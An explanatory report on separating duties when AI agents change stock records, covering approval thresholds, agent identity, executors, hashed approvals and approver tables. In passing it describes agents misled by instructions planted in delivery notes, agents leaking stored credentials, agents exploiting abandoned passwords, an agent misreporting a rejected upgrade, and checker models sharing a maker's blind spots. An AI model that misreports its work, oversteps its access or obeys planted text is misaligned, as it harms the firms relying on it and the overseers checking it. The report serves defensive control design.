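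Agents are especially likely to collect permissions this way, because their usefulness comes from working across systems. An employee who needs to finish a task in a second system may ask a colleague there for help, which brings in a second person without anyone planning it. An agent that does both parts of the task removes this unwritten check. Even a careful review may miss some of the agent's access. *Control 2.8*, part of a framework for financial firms that a GitHub user maintains, warns that checks based on group membership may not cover the accounts that software uses to act automatically.

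An agent that routes work can create a conflict even when every permission is correct. In an illustrative case from COSO, an AI workflow sends audit papers to a junior employee because of an incorrect entry in the expertise field. The remedy is a second check before the workflow routes high-risk papers. In a warehouse, an agent told to clear the approval queue quickly might send an address change to whichever supervisor is free, including the one who requested it.

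### Separating configuration from review

In its February 2026 guidance, COSO tells companies to separate the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve or review its output. COSO also calls for version histories and approvals for changes to an AI system's instructions, thresholds and the sources it consults.

The rule guards against honest mistakes as well as fraud. Suppose a warehouse manager tells the agent to treat any bin not scanned for 30 days as empty, and the agent writes off slow-moving parts that are still in their bins. If the manager also reviews the write-offs, they will look correct to her because they follow an instruction she believes is right. A dishonest manager could tell the agent to split one large adjustment into several of under $1,000 each and then sign off on the weekly report.

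Clark and Wilson use much the same reasoning to bar people who certify a program from running it. COSO gives a more detailed example of an agent that matches accounts and posts the results. The agent may post automatically only when its confidence is above a threshold the company has validated and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several parties, a log entry and a sample of later postings to confirm that they are still accurate.

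*Control 2.8* divides the work of putting an agent into service much more finely. For agents used across an enterprise, the creator, reviewer, approver and deployer must be four different people. For an agent used by one team, only the creator and approver must differ, and personal agents need no separation. A bank can probably find four people for each important agent, but a small distributor may have only one employee who understands the agent. It would then have to rely on a compensating control, such as a monthly review of configuration changes by the finance manager or an outside accountant.

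Even with a strict split between configuration and review, a supplier without access to the agent's settings may be able to change its behaviour by adding an instruction to a delivery note. Clark and Wilson's treatment of outside data would require a program to validate the note before the agent uses it. A program can easily validate a quantity field by accepting only whole numbers, but no known program can reliably validate free text.

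### A person, a fixed rule or a second agent

Whoever designs the separation has to choose what kind of checker to use. A person can do things that an automated checker can't, such as walking to the shelf, telephoning the customer, or recalling that this supplier always ships short in December. A person can also be held accountable for the decision. But people are slow, and they become less attentive when they have too many changes to approve. They may also accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, which is known as automation bias. If a supervisor sees only the agent's own explanation of a write-off, her review may add little independence.

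A fixed rule covers few cases but applies the same way every time. The distributor could block any second goods issue for the same delivery, or any change that cuts a reorder point by more than half. The second rule would have stopped the mistyped reorder point. Nobody can get past such a rule by inventing an emergency, and it doesn't repeat a language model's misreadings. But it misses problems its author did not foresee, and no simple rule on quantities can distinguish 200 missing parts from 200 parts in the next aisle.

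A second agent can do part of the checking. It can compare the address in a customer's email with the one in the order and object if they differ, and it can do this for all 1,000 daily changes. But it can be fooled in the same ways as the first agent, so a forged email that fools one may also fool the other without any collusion between them.

Ferraiolo and colleagues describe the aim of separating duties as making fraud and major errors impossible without deliberate collusion. This is a fair account of fraud by people but too strong for errors, since two honest clerks can misread the same smudged count sheet. The problem could be much worse with two agents, because both may have learned from similar data and may misread the sheet for the same reason.

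### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that different models tend to make the same mistakes. Its data include 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have produced agreement a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, agreement was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

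Using a different supplier's model reduced shared errors only somewhat. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, other things being equal, models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same underlying architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. A rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy had a larger effect there, adding roughly 5.5 points. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

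The finding about accuracy is a problem for a company that wants a strong maker and a strong checker, because the best models may be the ones whose mistakes overlap most. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this overlap, because when good models agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong, the researchers count it as a shared mistake. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate task, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions and the researchers compared the ratings with their own.

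These figures show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure what the distributor needs to know, which is how often the checker approves a change when the maker is wrong. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It only compared answers, so a checker that opens the order and reads the address might do considerably better.

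The study is also from June 2025, so it doesn't include the models a company would choose now. For agents handling actual stock, the evidence is mostly suggestive. Anthropic suspected that the two agents in Project Vend shared blind spots, but it did not design the trial to measure them.

### What gets past two checks

The distributor's figures show how much this overlap could matter. This example assumes that a checker examines every change, not only those above the threshold, and misses 30% of the 20 wrong changes a day (2% of the total). If the checker's misses are unrelated to what caused the agent's errors, six wrong changes a day get through, or 0.6% of the total.

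Now suppose that the checker shares the maker's blind spot on half of the 20 errors and misses all 10 of those. It still misses 30% of the other 10, or three, so 13 wrong changes get through each day, which is 1.3% of all changes. The two checks look the same on paper, but the second lets through more than twice as many errors.

In general, the rate of errors that get past the checker is e × [s + (1 − s) × m], where e is the maker's error rate, s is the share of errors in the blind spot the maker and checker share, and m is the checker's miss rate on the rest. The table shows the result for the distributor's 20 errors, in wrong changes per day.

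| Share of errors in the common blind spot | Checker misses 30% of the rest | Checker misses 10% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| A quarter | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 13 | 11 |
| Three-quarters | 16.5 | 15.5 |

When half the errors fall in the shared blind spot, a much more accurate checker reduces wrong changes from 13 a day to 11. Keeping the mediocre checker but shrinking the blind spot to a quarter of the errors reduces them to 9.5. The distributor might therefore gain more from giving the checker different evidence, such as the carrier's scan or the original count sheet, than from buying a better model to read the same explanation.

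The half is an assumption, and Kim and colleagues' 60% can't replace it because it measures something else. The meaning of the 30% depends on how the company tests the checker. If an employee plants invented errors in a batch of changes and the checker misses 30% of them, that figure may not measure the blind spot at all, because the errors came from a person. If the company instead collects mistakes its agent has really made and the checker misses 30% of those, the figure already includes the overlap and 0.6% is the right estimate. Collecting real mistakes takes longer, but without them the company can't tell whether it is closer to six a day or 13.

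### The case for agent checkers

SafePaaS recommends that agents propose changes but never approve them. That is a sensible default for large write-offs and redirected shipments, but as a general rule it doesn't account for small changes, which usually take effect without anyone checking them first.

About 18 of the distributor's 20 daily errors fall below its threshold, if small changes are as likely to be wrong as large ones. A second agent that shares the maker's blind spot on half the errors and misses 30% of the rest would still stop about six of the 18. That is poor for a checker but clearly better than having none. COSO similarly lists cross-checking by independent models among the ways generative AI can help govern itself, and says such checks would otherwise be impractical at scale.

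Checking a change can also be easier than making it. An agent filling several orders from limited stock has to balance dates, suppliers and quantities, while a second agent checking one of the resulting shipments may only need to confirm that the address matches the customer's order and that the item is in stock. In the case Li and colleagues described, an agent reported an upgrade that the software had rejected. A checker could have caught the problem by comparing the agent's message with the database.

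The drawback is false alarms. Suppose the checker examines all 1,000 changes a day and wrongly objects to 5% of the 980 correct ones. That produces 49 false alarms, alongside seven valid objections if half the errors are in the common blind spot. Somebody then has to review 56 objections, of which only one in eight is justified, and will be tempted to click through them without reading. Fixed rules can reduce the number of objections to review by catching duplicates and impossible quantities before either agent has to use its judgement.

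The risk of using a second agent depends largely on whether it adds to the existing checks or replaces one. If it can only block a change or send it to a person, it can't directly let through anything the existing checks would have stopped, though people may check less carefully because they believe it has already caught the problems. If its approval replaces a supervisor's, any error that the supervisor would have caught but the agent misses will now get through. The distributor should test both on the same real mistakes before replacing the supervisor's approval.

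## How software enforces the separation

The Replit incident showed that a rule gives little protection if it exists only in an agent's instructions. Software can enforce the distributor's $1,000 approval threshold by preventing the agent from posting changes itself. One design lets the agent read records and submit proposals but gives write permission to a separate program, the executor, which acts only on approved proposals.

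### One write-off, step by step

A cycle count shows that a bin is empty, but the stock record lists 200 parts there at $45 each. The agent proposes to write them off. The table shows how that proposal moves through the system.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads | The count sheet and the stock record | Two figures: 200 on record, none counted | The record is out of date, or the sheet contains a planted instruction |
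| The agent drafts | Those figures and the company's rules | A proposal with the part, bin, quantity and reason | The agent enters the wrong bin |
| A policy check runs | The proposal and the unit cost | A decision to post it, refuse it or send it to a checker | No rule covers this type of change |
| A checker decides | The proposal and the evidence for it | An approval or a refusal | The checker started the request, or sees a summary that differs from the change |
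| The executor posts | The approved proposal and the current stock record | One adjustment, or an error message | The stock has moved, or a retry posts the change twice |
| The ERP system logs | The posting and the identities behind it | A lasting record of the change | The entry names the wrong party, or somebody can edit it |

The agent should submit its proposal as separate fields, because a program can't reliably compare a sentence such as "clear the missing stock in aisle 4" with a dollar limit. The policy check is a fixed program that applies the company's rules to those fields. It should take the unit cost from the ERP system and calculate the $9,000 itself. If it accepted the agent's figure, a misplaced decimal point could turn the write-off into a $900 change that needs no approval. It also has to add related changes together, because otherwise ten write-offs of 20 parts, at $900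 each, would all pass.

According to OpenAI's guidance on agent security for companies, these controls must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Retrieved text must also be unable to authorise a consequential action on its own. If a supplier's delivery note contains the words "write-off already approved by the warehouse manager", the agent may treat the write-off as approved, but the policy check should accept an approval only from the approval system.

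### Why an agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an employee's login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, describes insurance companies whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The systems record each decision as the adjuster's own. The Foundation doesn't say how common this is. Sharing a login this way defeats segregation of duties. If the distributor's agent uses the login of a supervisor who is allowed to approve write-offs, it can approve its own proposals, and the log will name her as the approver.

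The log also becomes much less useful in an investigation. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that the log may show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee acted, the agent acted for her, or the agent took an unexpected route.

An AI agent that inherits an old service account, which is an account created for software instead of a person, can get permissions that nobody decided to give it. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a team in a hurry puts a purchasing agent on an existing account with broad permissions. The agent later changes suppliers' bank details during a routine data "fix", and the finance system approves the changes automatically. In a warehouse, an account set up years ago to import goods receipts might also be able to post write-offs.

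In security advice from July 2026, Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. A company whose agents share one password can't tell their actions apart or shut off one agent without shutting off the rest.

Sources differ on how long an agent's identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposes a short-lived identity for each agent, while Microsoft says most companies keep the identity stable and make the permissions temporary. A stable identity seems better for the distributor, because an auditor could find every write-off the agent proposed in a year under one name. If a company starts many copies of an agent for single tasks, each copy could have its own temporary identifier linked to the stable one.

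### Linking the agent to a person

The log should show who acted and for whom. Companies can record this through delegation, in which a person gives an agent part of their authority without sharing their password. Many do it with OAuth 2.0, a standard under which a login service issues tokens, which are pieces of data that a program presents with each request to show what it may do.

*Agent Identity Security*, from the access-control vendor Permit.io, points to an OAuth extension called token exchange. When a sales representative asks the agent to redirect an order, the agent presents her token along with proof of its own identity. The login service returns a new token that can name both of them. The order system can then allow only what both are permitted to do, so neither gains access through the other. The approval system can also read her name from the token and bar her from approving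 the change.

An agent needs a separate token for each person's request. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several people within a single task. If the agent combined their permissions, it could use a shipping manager's authority to carry out a sales representative's request.

Delegation is harder when one agent calls another. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, also from Permit.io, explains that the system at the end of the chain often receives only the last agent's credential. Suppose the representative may redirect orders only for her own customers, and her agent passes the request to a shipping agent that may redirect any order. Unless the software carries her limits along the chain, the transport system will accept a change to an order she may not redirect. NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) names Transaction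 Tokens, a specification intended to carry such limits between systems, but describes such work as still evolving.

Linking an approval to a person was also still an open problem in early 2026. In a February NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a human has to authorise an action, and how to make agents' logs tamper-proof.

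### Narrow permissions that expire

Many companies connect software with an API key, a long password that lets one program call another. According to NIST, a static key doesn't prove who is using it, gives broad access, and often sits unprotected in configuration files and logs. Anyone who finds the distributor's key could post adjustments until somebody cancels the key.

To limit the damage, a token can expire after five minutes and work only with the inventory system. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a company specify the permission in detail, such as one adjustment of up to 200 units of one part in one bin. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a secret cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

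These controls don't make the agent more accurate. An agent given a five-minute token for the wrong bin can still adjust that bin, but it can't use the token to release a shipment.

Microsoft's July advice describes how agents tend to acquire too much access. A team gives an agent a broad reading role because its first task is only to look things up. The team then asks the agent to fix the problems it finds, and somebody grants it a larger role instead of redesigning the existing one. Microsoft recommends separate roles, or separate tools, for reading and writing. High-impact actions such as deletions should need a further approval when the agent attempts them, and any extra permission should end with the task that required it.

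The advice is about agents in general, with examples such as support tickets and documents, so a distributor has to adapt it. A reading role could cover stock records, count sheets and orders, with separate writing roles for posting adjustments and releasing shipments. But separating the roles adds little protection if the agent can switch on a writing role at any time. An executor avoids this problem because the agent never has a writing role.

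Several narrow roles can still add up to a broad one, as Kuhn showed. Microsoft therefore advises companies to analyse an agent's combined permissions. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* mentions one tool for this, made by the security company Delinea, that lets AI assistants look for segregation-of-duties conflicts across several applications but not change anything. This limit is sensible because an assistant that could edit permissions while checking them would create a new conflict.

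### NIST's ten tenets

The nearest thing to an official design for these identity controls appeared on 27 October 2026, when Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten tenets with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them by theme:

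- An agent has its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and a company can trace it back to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do are separate from its own decisions about what to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, captures its actions.

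The main reason to have a policy check and an executor is to separate rules from decisions. The agent can decide that 200 parts are missing and should be written off, but a program outside the agent determines whether the write-off needs approval. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", so training a model to be careful doesn't replace controls on its access.

In a confused deputy attack, somebody without authority tricks a program that has it. For example, a forged email might cause the shipping agent to send a pallet to a new address. Biometric Update lists four of the tenets that have to work together to stop such an attack: delegation, minimal access, separate policy, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. At the distributor, delegation would show that no employee had asked for the new address, and a fixed rule could refuse any redirection without such a request.

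The tenets cover identity and access, so the distributor still has to decide whether $1,000 is the right limit and who should approve a write-off. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, so a company buying a product advertised as following the tenets should ask which ones it meets.

### Tying an approval to one exact change

An approval is useful only if it applies to the change that the executor posts. If the checker's approval is tied to request number 812 and the agent can still edit that request, the agent could raise the quantity from 200 to 2,000 after she approves it.

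Software can prevent this with a hash function, which turns the proposal's fields into a short code. Changing even one digit in the fields produces a different code, for all practical purposes. Let c be the proposal that the checker saw, H(c) its hash, and v the version number of the stock record at that moment. The approval system stores H(c), v, the checker's identity and an expiry time, and signs them so that the agent can't forge an approval. When the executor receives a proposal c′ to post, it goes ahead only if:

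- H(c′) = H(c), so the content is the same
- the stock record is still at version v
- the approval has not expired
- the checker is not the maker.

Matching hashes show that the content is unchanged, but not whether it is correct or what the checker read. If the agent summarizes a proposal for 200 parts as "20 parts" and the checker reads only the summary, she approves 200 and the hashes still match. The approval screen should therefore display the hashed fields, with the agent's explanation clearly separate.

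The version number is needed because stock keeps moving while a proposal waits. Suppose the checker approves the write-off of 200 parts at 10:00, a clerk receives 50 new parts into the same bin, raising the record to 250, and the executor posts the write-off at 10:30. If the approved change was "set the quantity to zero", the executor erases 50 good parts worth $2,250 from the record, whereas "reduce the quantity by 200" correctly leaves 50.

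"Reduce by 200" isn't always safer, though. Suppose the clerk instead finds 60 of the missing parts in the next aisle and moves them there in the system, so the bin's record falls to 140. "Reduce by 200" then produces a balance of minus 60, while "set to zero" correctly writes off the 140 parts still missing, worth $6,300. Neither wording works in both cases, so the executor should stop when the version has changed and ask the agent for a new proposal. The ERP system also has to compare versions and post the change as one indivisible step, because a receipt could otherwise arrive between the two.

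Under this rule, approvals for popular parts can keep lapsing before anyone can use them if the record changes every few minutes. The distributor could freeze the bin during the recount, or track versions for each bin separately so that sales from other bins don't invalidate the approval. It could also let the approval survive movements below a set limit, but someone would have to choose that limit.

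An approval also needs a time limit, because the evidence can become outdated while the record stays the same. For example, a worker may find the parts on Tuesday but not enter them until Wednesday. Approval to redirect a shipment depends less on the stock level than on the delivery address and whether the goods are still in the building, so it should lapse if the address changes or the goods leave.

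### Posting the change once

The executor is a good place to keep the write credential because language models can leak secrets. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes Okta's tests of agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source platform. Researchers asked one agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and it entered all its stored passwords and keys in a visible field without being asked to. Another agent revealed a token and only then warned the researchers to cancel it. Okta sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, but its main point, that an agent can't reveal a credential it never received, hardly depends on them.

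An executor can be a short program with fixed rules, which makes it much easier to test than an agent. It resembles the approved programs in Clark and Wilson's model. But a fault in the executor could affect every change, so the people who configure the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. Microsoft also advises that each receiving system check permissions on every call instead of relying on an earlier program to have done so.

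A lost network reply can also cause the same change to be posted twice. The executor may send a goods issue for 20 parts, and the ERP system may post it, but the reply gets lost. The executor treats the request as failed and sends it again. Recorded stock then falls from 200 to 160 instead of 180, and both entries look normal.

The usual way to prevent duplicate postings is an idempotency key, a unique number that stays with a request through every retry. The ERP system stores the key with the result of the first attempt. If the same key arrives again, the system returns that result and posts nothing. This works only if the key is tied to the proposal rather than to each attempt. If an agent sees an error and drafts the same change again, the new draft gets a new key, and the ERP system treats the draft as a new request. Banerjee and colleagues' trial, in which an agent processed one sale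 twice, shows why a company also needs a business rule, such as blocking a second goods issue for the same delivery line.

If the ERP system doesn't accept these keys, the executor can search for an existing posting with the same reference before retrying. This is less reliable because the search may find nothing while the first request is still in progress.

### Direct access to the database

The controls described so far work only if changes go through the ERP software, but the records are stored in a database underneath it. A program with the database password can change a stock count from 200 to 0 with one command, bypassing the ERP system's roles, approval limits and application log. The command also doesn't create the matching accounting entry, so the stock table shows no parts while the ledger still shows $9,000 of inventory.

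Neither the agent nor the executor should have a credential that can write to the database. The agent can read from a copy or through a read-only account. The company should also look for old passwords in scripts and shared folders, since NIST warns that agents may find abandoned credentials and use them to gain more access.

That warning is consistent with guidance that NIST and two other US agencies published on 16 October 2026 for organisations training or testing advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies tell these organisations to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The guidance may also apply to companies that use agents. A warehouse agent with a narrow job may never look for a way around its limits, but removing an unused password takes very little effort.

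Comparing the stock table with the ledger's inventory account every day adds a detective control. A direct edit to the quantity would make the two differ by $9,000.

### Logs that an investigator can use

Microsoft says a log of an agent's actions should include the agent's identity, the role and permissions it used, the record it accessed, what it did, when, and on whose behalf. The log also needs a common reference number that links entries in different systems. For the distributor's write-off, the entry should also include the old and new quantities, the checker's identity and the hash of the approved proposal. An auditor could then trace a $9,000 expense in the ledger back to the count sheet.

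A transcript of the agent's messages is a poor substitute for the receiving system's log, as the rejected access upgrade in Li and colleagues' study showed. In a December 2026 opinion article in TechRadar, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company argues that an agent's account of itself is a claim and not evidence. He recommends relying on the receiving system's log and keeping it where the agent can't reach it.

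The people who run the agent shouldn't be able to edit the log either. A company can make tampering visible by including in each entry a hash of the previous entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the link to the next. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system.

An audit log can be misleading even if no one has altered it. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes a May 2026 guide from six national cybersecurity agencies, which describes an agent with too much access acting under a trusted identity. The system then "produces audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection". If the agent used a supervisor's login, the log names the supervisor instead of the agent, and protecting the log from changes does not correct this.

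### What SAP, Oracle and Microsoft provide

The large ERP vendors already offer parts of this design. When Oracle's Fulfillment Processing Assistant suggests a storage area, the manager who requested the shipment is usually the one who confirms it, so she is checking her own request. With Oracle's inventory-aging agent, selecting a return or transfer may count as a separate approval, depending on who selects it.

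Microsoft's connector for Dynamics 365 limits the agent to the permissions of its security role and blocks its access to the forms that could widen that role. But if the role allows the agent to post adjustments, the role alone doesn't require a separate approver for large ones.

To enforce the separation, a company can use approval features that software vendors built for human users. SAP's software can cap the value of stock differences that a group of users may post. Oracle's can hold a cycle-count adjustment for approval when it exceeds a set tolerance, and Dynamics 365 can route inventory journals, which record stock adjustments, through an approval workflow.

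These features may not cover every way an agent can remove stock. A tolerance on cycle counts, for instance, may not stop an agent from scrapping the same parts through a different transaction. The distributor can check by using the agent's account on a test copy of the system and trying to remove $9,000 of stock in every way the account allows.

### Holding a change before it takes effect

A hold period is a delay between approving a change and carrying it out. Amazon Web Services notes that an agent can complete an unintended action before a person has time to intervene. A hold provides that time, but it only postpones an error unless a person or program checks the change before it takes effect.

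The right length for a hold depends on what happens next in the warehouse. A 30-minute hold on address changes does little harm in the morning, but if the truck leaves at 16:00, a correct change made at 15:45 will miss it. The distributor could block the 200 missing parts from sale immediately, so that customers can't order parts that may not exist, and post the write-off that evening after a recount. The executor should compare version numbers at the end of the hold, because stock may move during it.

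A hold also complicates an emergency shutdown. Zuplo cites a survey by the security vendor Kiteworks in which 60% of organisations said they could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Even if a company can disable its agent's account, approved changes may still be in the queue, and the executor will post them on schedule unless somebody pauses it too.

### Reversing a change afterwards

Accountants normally correct a wrong posting by adding a reversing entry, which has the opposite effect, and keeping both entries. If somebody finds the missing parts, reversing the write-off puts $9,000 back into inventory and removes the expense.

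If the write-off is recorded in December and reversed in January, December's profit stays $9,000 too low unless the accountants adjust the earlier period. The reversal also doesn't undo decisions that people or software made in between. If the planning software ordered 200 replacement parts, somebody has to cancel that order separately. A reversal is also a write action, so it needs its own limits. Otherwise, an agent could use one to undo a change that a checker had approved.

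A reversal can make stock records less accurate if the goods have already left. Suppose the agent confirms the wrong shipment and a truck drives away with 200 parts. Reversing the goods issue corrects the cost entry and raises recorded stock by 200, but the parts are still on the road. The order system may then allocate them to another customer. The distributor should first ask the carrier to stop or return the truck, and should record the parts as in transit until a worker has received them. Only then should it make them available again. If the customer already has an invoice, the distributor must also issue a credit.

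The last useful check on a shipment therefore comes before the truck leaves. Microsoft advises companies to practise shutting off an agent and undoing its changes before they need to. A realistic drill for the distributor would include a wrong shipment as well as a wrong write-off, and someone would phone the carrier to find out how late it can turn a truck around.

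## Who signs off on which change

The distributor's executor posts any change that carries a valid approval, so the control depends on choosing the right approver. Companies have to choose an approver for three decisions: whether the agent may make a class of changes at all, whether one proposed change should go ahead, and whether somebody may alter the agent's prompt, limits or tools. The right approver can differ between these decisions.

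### Permission, approval and configuration

Standing approval lets the agent make a class of changes without asking each time. The distributor has given it for changes of up to $1,000, which covers 920 changes a day. About 18 of those will be wrong, so whoever grants the approval accepts a steady loss on the company's behalf. The managers whose budgets cover that loss should therefore grant it, usually the head of operations, together with finance for anything that changes the value of stock. COSO suggests that a committee from legal, compliance, IT, risk management and business operations approve high-impact uses of AI. A committee would be too slow to approve individual write-offs, but it suits standing approval, which the company grants once and then reviews.

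Per-change approval is a narrower decision than whether an agent should be writing off stock at all. When the agent proposes to write off 23 parts for $1,035, the checker only has to find out whether those parts are gone. She may not need to be very senior, but she needs access to the shelf or to someone who can go and look.

Changes to the agent's configuration need several approvers, as COSO recommends. At the distributor, the agent's owner could propose a new prompt, inventory control could test it on old count sheets, finance could approve it, and IT could deploy it. IT might notice that a new tool comes with write access, which the finance manager would probably miss. In one of COSO's examples, an expense-monitoring model returns to service only after people have tested it alongside the previous version and both the control's owner and its reviewers have signed off.

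Some approval screens offer an "always allow" button beside the ordinary approval button. A supervisor who clicks it for one write-off has granted a standing approval, possibly well beyond her own authority. Raising the agent's limit to shorten the approval queue has a similar effect, because changes that used to need a checker no longer do. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automatic posting. The distributor could remove the button and require the managers who granted the agent's standing approval to sign any increase in the limit.

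Some configuration changes come from the vendor. If it replaces the model, the agent may behave differently even though nobody at the distributor approved the change. COSO says companies should reassess such a change before it affects operations, and describes a supply chain team that rechecks its forecasts against recent results after a vendor's update. A company that gets no warning can't reassess the change in time. It could suspend the standing approval whenever the model version changes, but then people would have to review all 1,000 changes a day until the agent passed its tests again. Requiring advance notice in the contract would be much easier.

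### Delegation-of-authority tables and named owners

Many companies keep a delegation-of-authority table. Each row is a type of decision, such as writing off stock or giving a customer credit, and the columns show which job titles can make it and up to what amount. Authority starts with the board or the owner of the business and passes down, so nobody can delegate more authority than they have. If a shift supervisor can write off only $500 of stock, she can't give the agent standing approval to write off $990.

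The agent should appear in this table as the delegate of a named person. An entry might allow it to write off up to $1,000 of stock per change, on the finance manager's authority, until 31 March. The expiry date makes somebody look at the agent's record before renewing the permission. The table also needs a row for changes to the agent's configuration, such as edits to its prompt. Older tables, written for human employees, are unlikely to have one.

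COSO similarly recommends that companies define posting authority by role, so that the right to post an adjustment depends on a person's job rather than on which account has access. Each AI tool should have a named owner who is responsible for its objectives, risks and controls and has enough authority to change it. COSO also recommends a responsibility matrix for items such as prompts and the data an agent consults, showing who does the work on each item, who answers for it, who gives advice and who needs to be informed.

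COSO warns that naming an owner who lacks the necessary skills "invites failure". The distributor shouldn't make a junior analyst the owner just because he wrote the prompt. He may understand the agent better than anyone, but he doesn't have the authority to tell the head of operations to stop using it. COSO's advice fits long-standing accounting practice, but COSO offers no data on whether companies that follow it post fewer wrong changes.

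### Comparing the possible approvers

A good approver knows the facts, gains nothing from approving or rejecting the change, and has the authority to accept the loss if the decision is wrong. The table shows how six candidates rate on these points, based on typical job descriptions. A company should adjust the ratings to fit its own.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the facts | Independence from the result | Authority to bear the loss |
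|---|---|---|---|
| User who made the request | Knows the reason for it, but may not have seen the goods | None | Usually little |
| Warehouse or logistics manager | Best on goods and trucks | Weak when shortages or delays count against her | Covers her own site |
| Inventory control | Good on counts and stock records | Good, unless it made the count | Moderate |
| Finance | Good on value, poor on the goods themselves | Good for most stock changes, weaker near a reporting deadline | Usually the highest |
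| IT | Good on the software, poor on the goods | Good, unless its own software caused the problem | Little outside its own budget |
| Agent's named owner | Good on the agent's usual mistakes | Weak, because she wants the agent to succeed | Depends on her main job |

The warehouse manager can check the shelf herself, but if the company judges her on missing stock, she has a reason to accept an explanation that removes a shortage from the records. She should supply evidence for a write-off, and somebody else should approve it. Finance can accept a $9,000 loss, but it may know nothing about the parts beyond what the agent has written.

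The agent's owner has a less obvious conflict of interest. COSO suggests tying performance objectives to AI results, including adoption rates, accuracy and compliance. An owner whose bonus depends on how many changes the agent completes has a reason to approve doubtful ones. The owner is better suited to investigating patterns, such as a rise in rejected proposals from one warehouse, than to approving individual changes.

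IT should not normally approve any of the stock changes, even though its administrators often have the technical power to do so. An administrator can confirm that the agent used the right account and that the ERP system accepted the entry, but not whether a customer in Denver really moved.

### Six changes at the distributor

These assignments apply to changes that need a checker. The maker is the agent together with whoever started the request. Neither the agent nor any other agent that shares its model, instructions and information may check these changes.

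| Change | Maker | Checker | Who else must not approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of 200 parts to another warehouse | The agent, for a stock planner | The receiving warehouse's manager | The sending warehouse's manager |
| Count adjustment from 200 parts to 170 | The agent, using a worker's count sheet | Inventory control, after a second count | The worker who counted, or anyone who handles those parts |
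| Write-off of 200 damaged parts | The agent, for the warehouse manager | Inventory control for the damage, then finance for the loss | The warehouse manager, or whoever disposes of the parts |
| New reorder point of 50 instead of 500 | The agent, on a schedule set by its owner | A stock planner | The owner, or the buyer who approves the resulting orders |
| New delivery address on one order | The agent, for a sales representative | Customer service, after contacting the customer | The representative, or whoever releases the shipment |
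| Release of a held shipment | The agent, for the shipping desk | The department that placed the hold | The shipping manager, or the order's sales representative |

A transfer between sites doesn't change the company's total stock, so a warehouse that is 200 parts short could hide the gap by recording a transfer of parts it doesn't have. The records would then show those parts as in transit. Only the receiving site can confirm whether the parts arrived, so its staff should count what arrives before anyone records the receipt. The agent shouldn't be able to post both ends of the transfer by itself.

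The count adjustment removes 30 parts worth $1,350. A second worker should repeat the count without seeing the first result or the system's figure, since people tend to find the number they expect. An upward adjustment needs the same care. Thirty extra parts on the shelf may belong to an order that somebody confirmed as shipped but never sent, and adding them to stock would hide the mistake.

Inventory control and finance both check the $9,000 write-off because inventory control can establish that the parts are damaged, while finance can decide whether the company should accept the expense or first try to recover the money from the supplier or an insurer.

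A change to the reorder point has no dollar value, so the policy check has to send it to a planner based on the type of change. She can check that the new reorder point covers the 400 parts the distributor sells while it waits for a delivery. The buyer may know more about the supplier and should tell her about any delays, but he shouldn't approve the change because he would be justifying his own purchases.

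Customer service should confirm a change of delivery address with the customer, using a phone number or email address that was on file before the request, because a forged message will probably include the forger's own contact details. If the agent proposes changing the customer's default address, the team that maintains customer records should approve it too, because the change will affect later orders.

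Who should approve the release of a held shipment depends on why somebody held it. Finance should release an order held for an unpaid bill, and the quality team should release one held for a suspected defect. If both placed holds, both must approve the release. The record must therefore include the reason, because the policy check can't identify the right approver from an "on hold" status alone. The shipping manager can often see that the goods are ready to go, but she may also be under pressure to fill the truck.

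### Certifying hazardous goods

US regulations determine who signs for some shipments, and a company's own approval table can't override those rules. A company that hands hazardous goods, such as drums of solvent, to an outside carrier must usually certify on the shipping paper that it has classified, packaged, marked and labelled them correctly.

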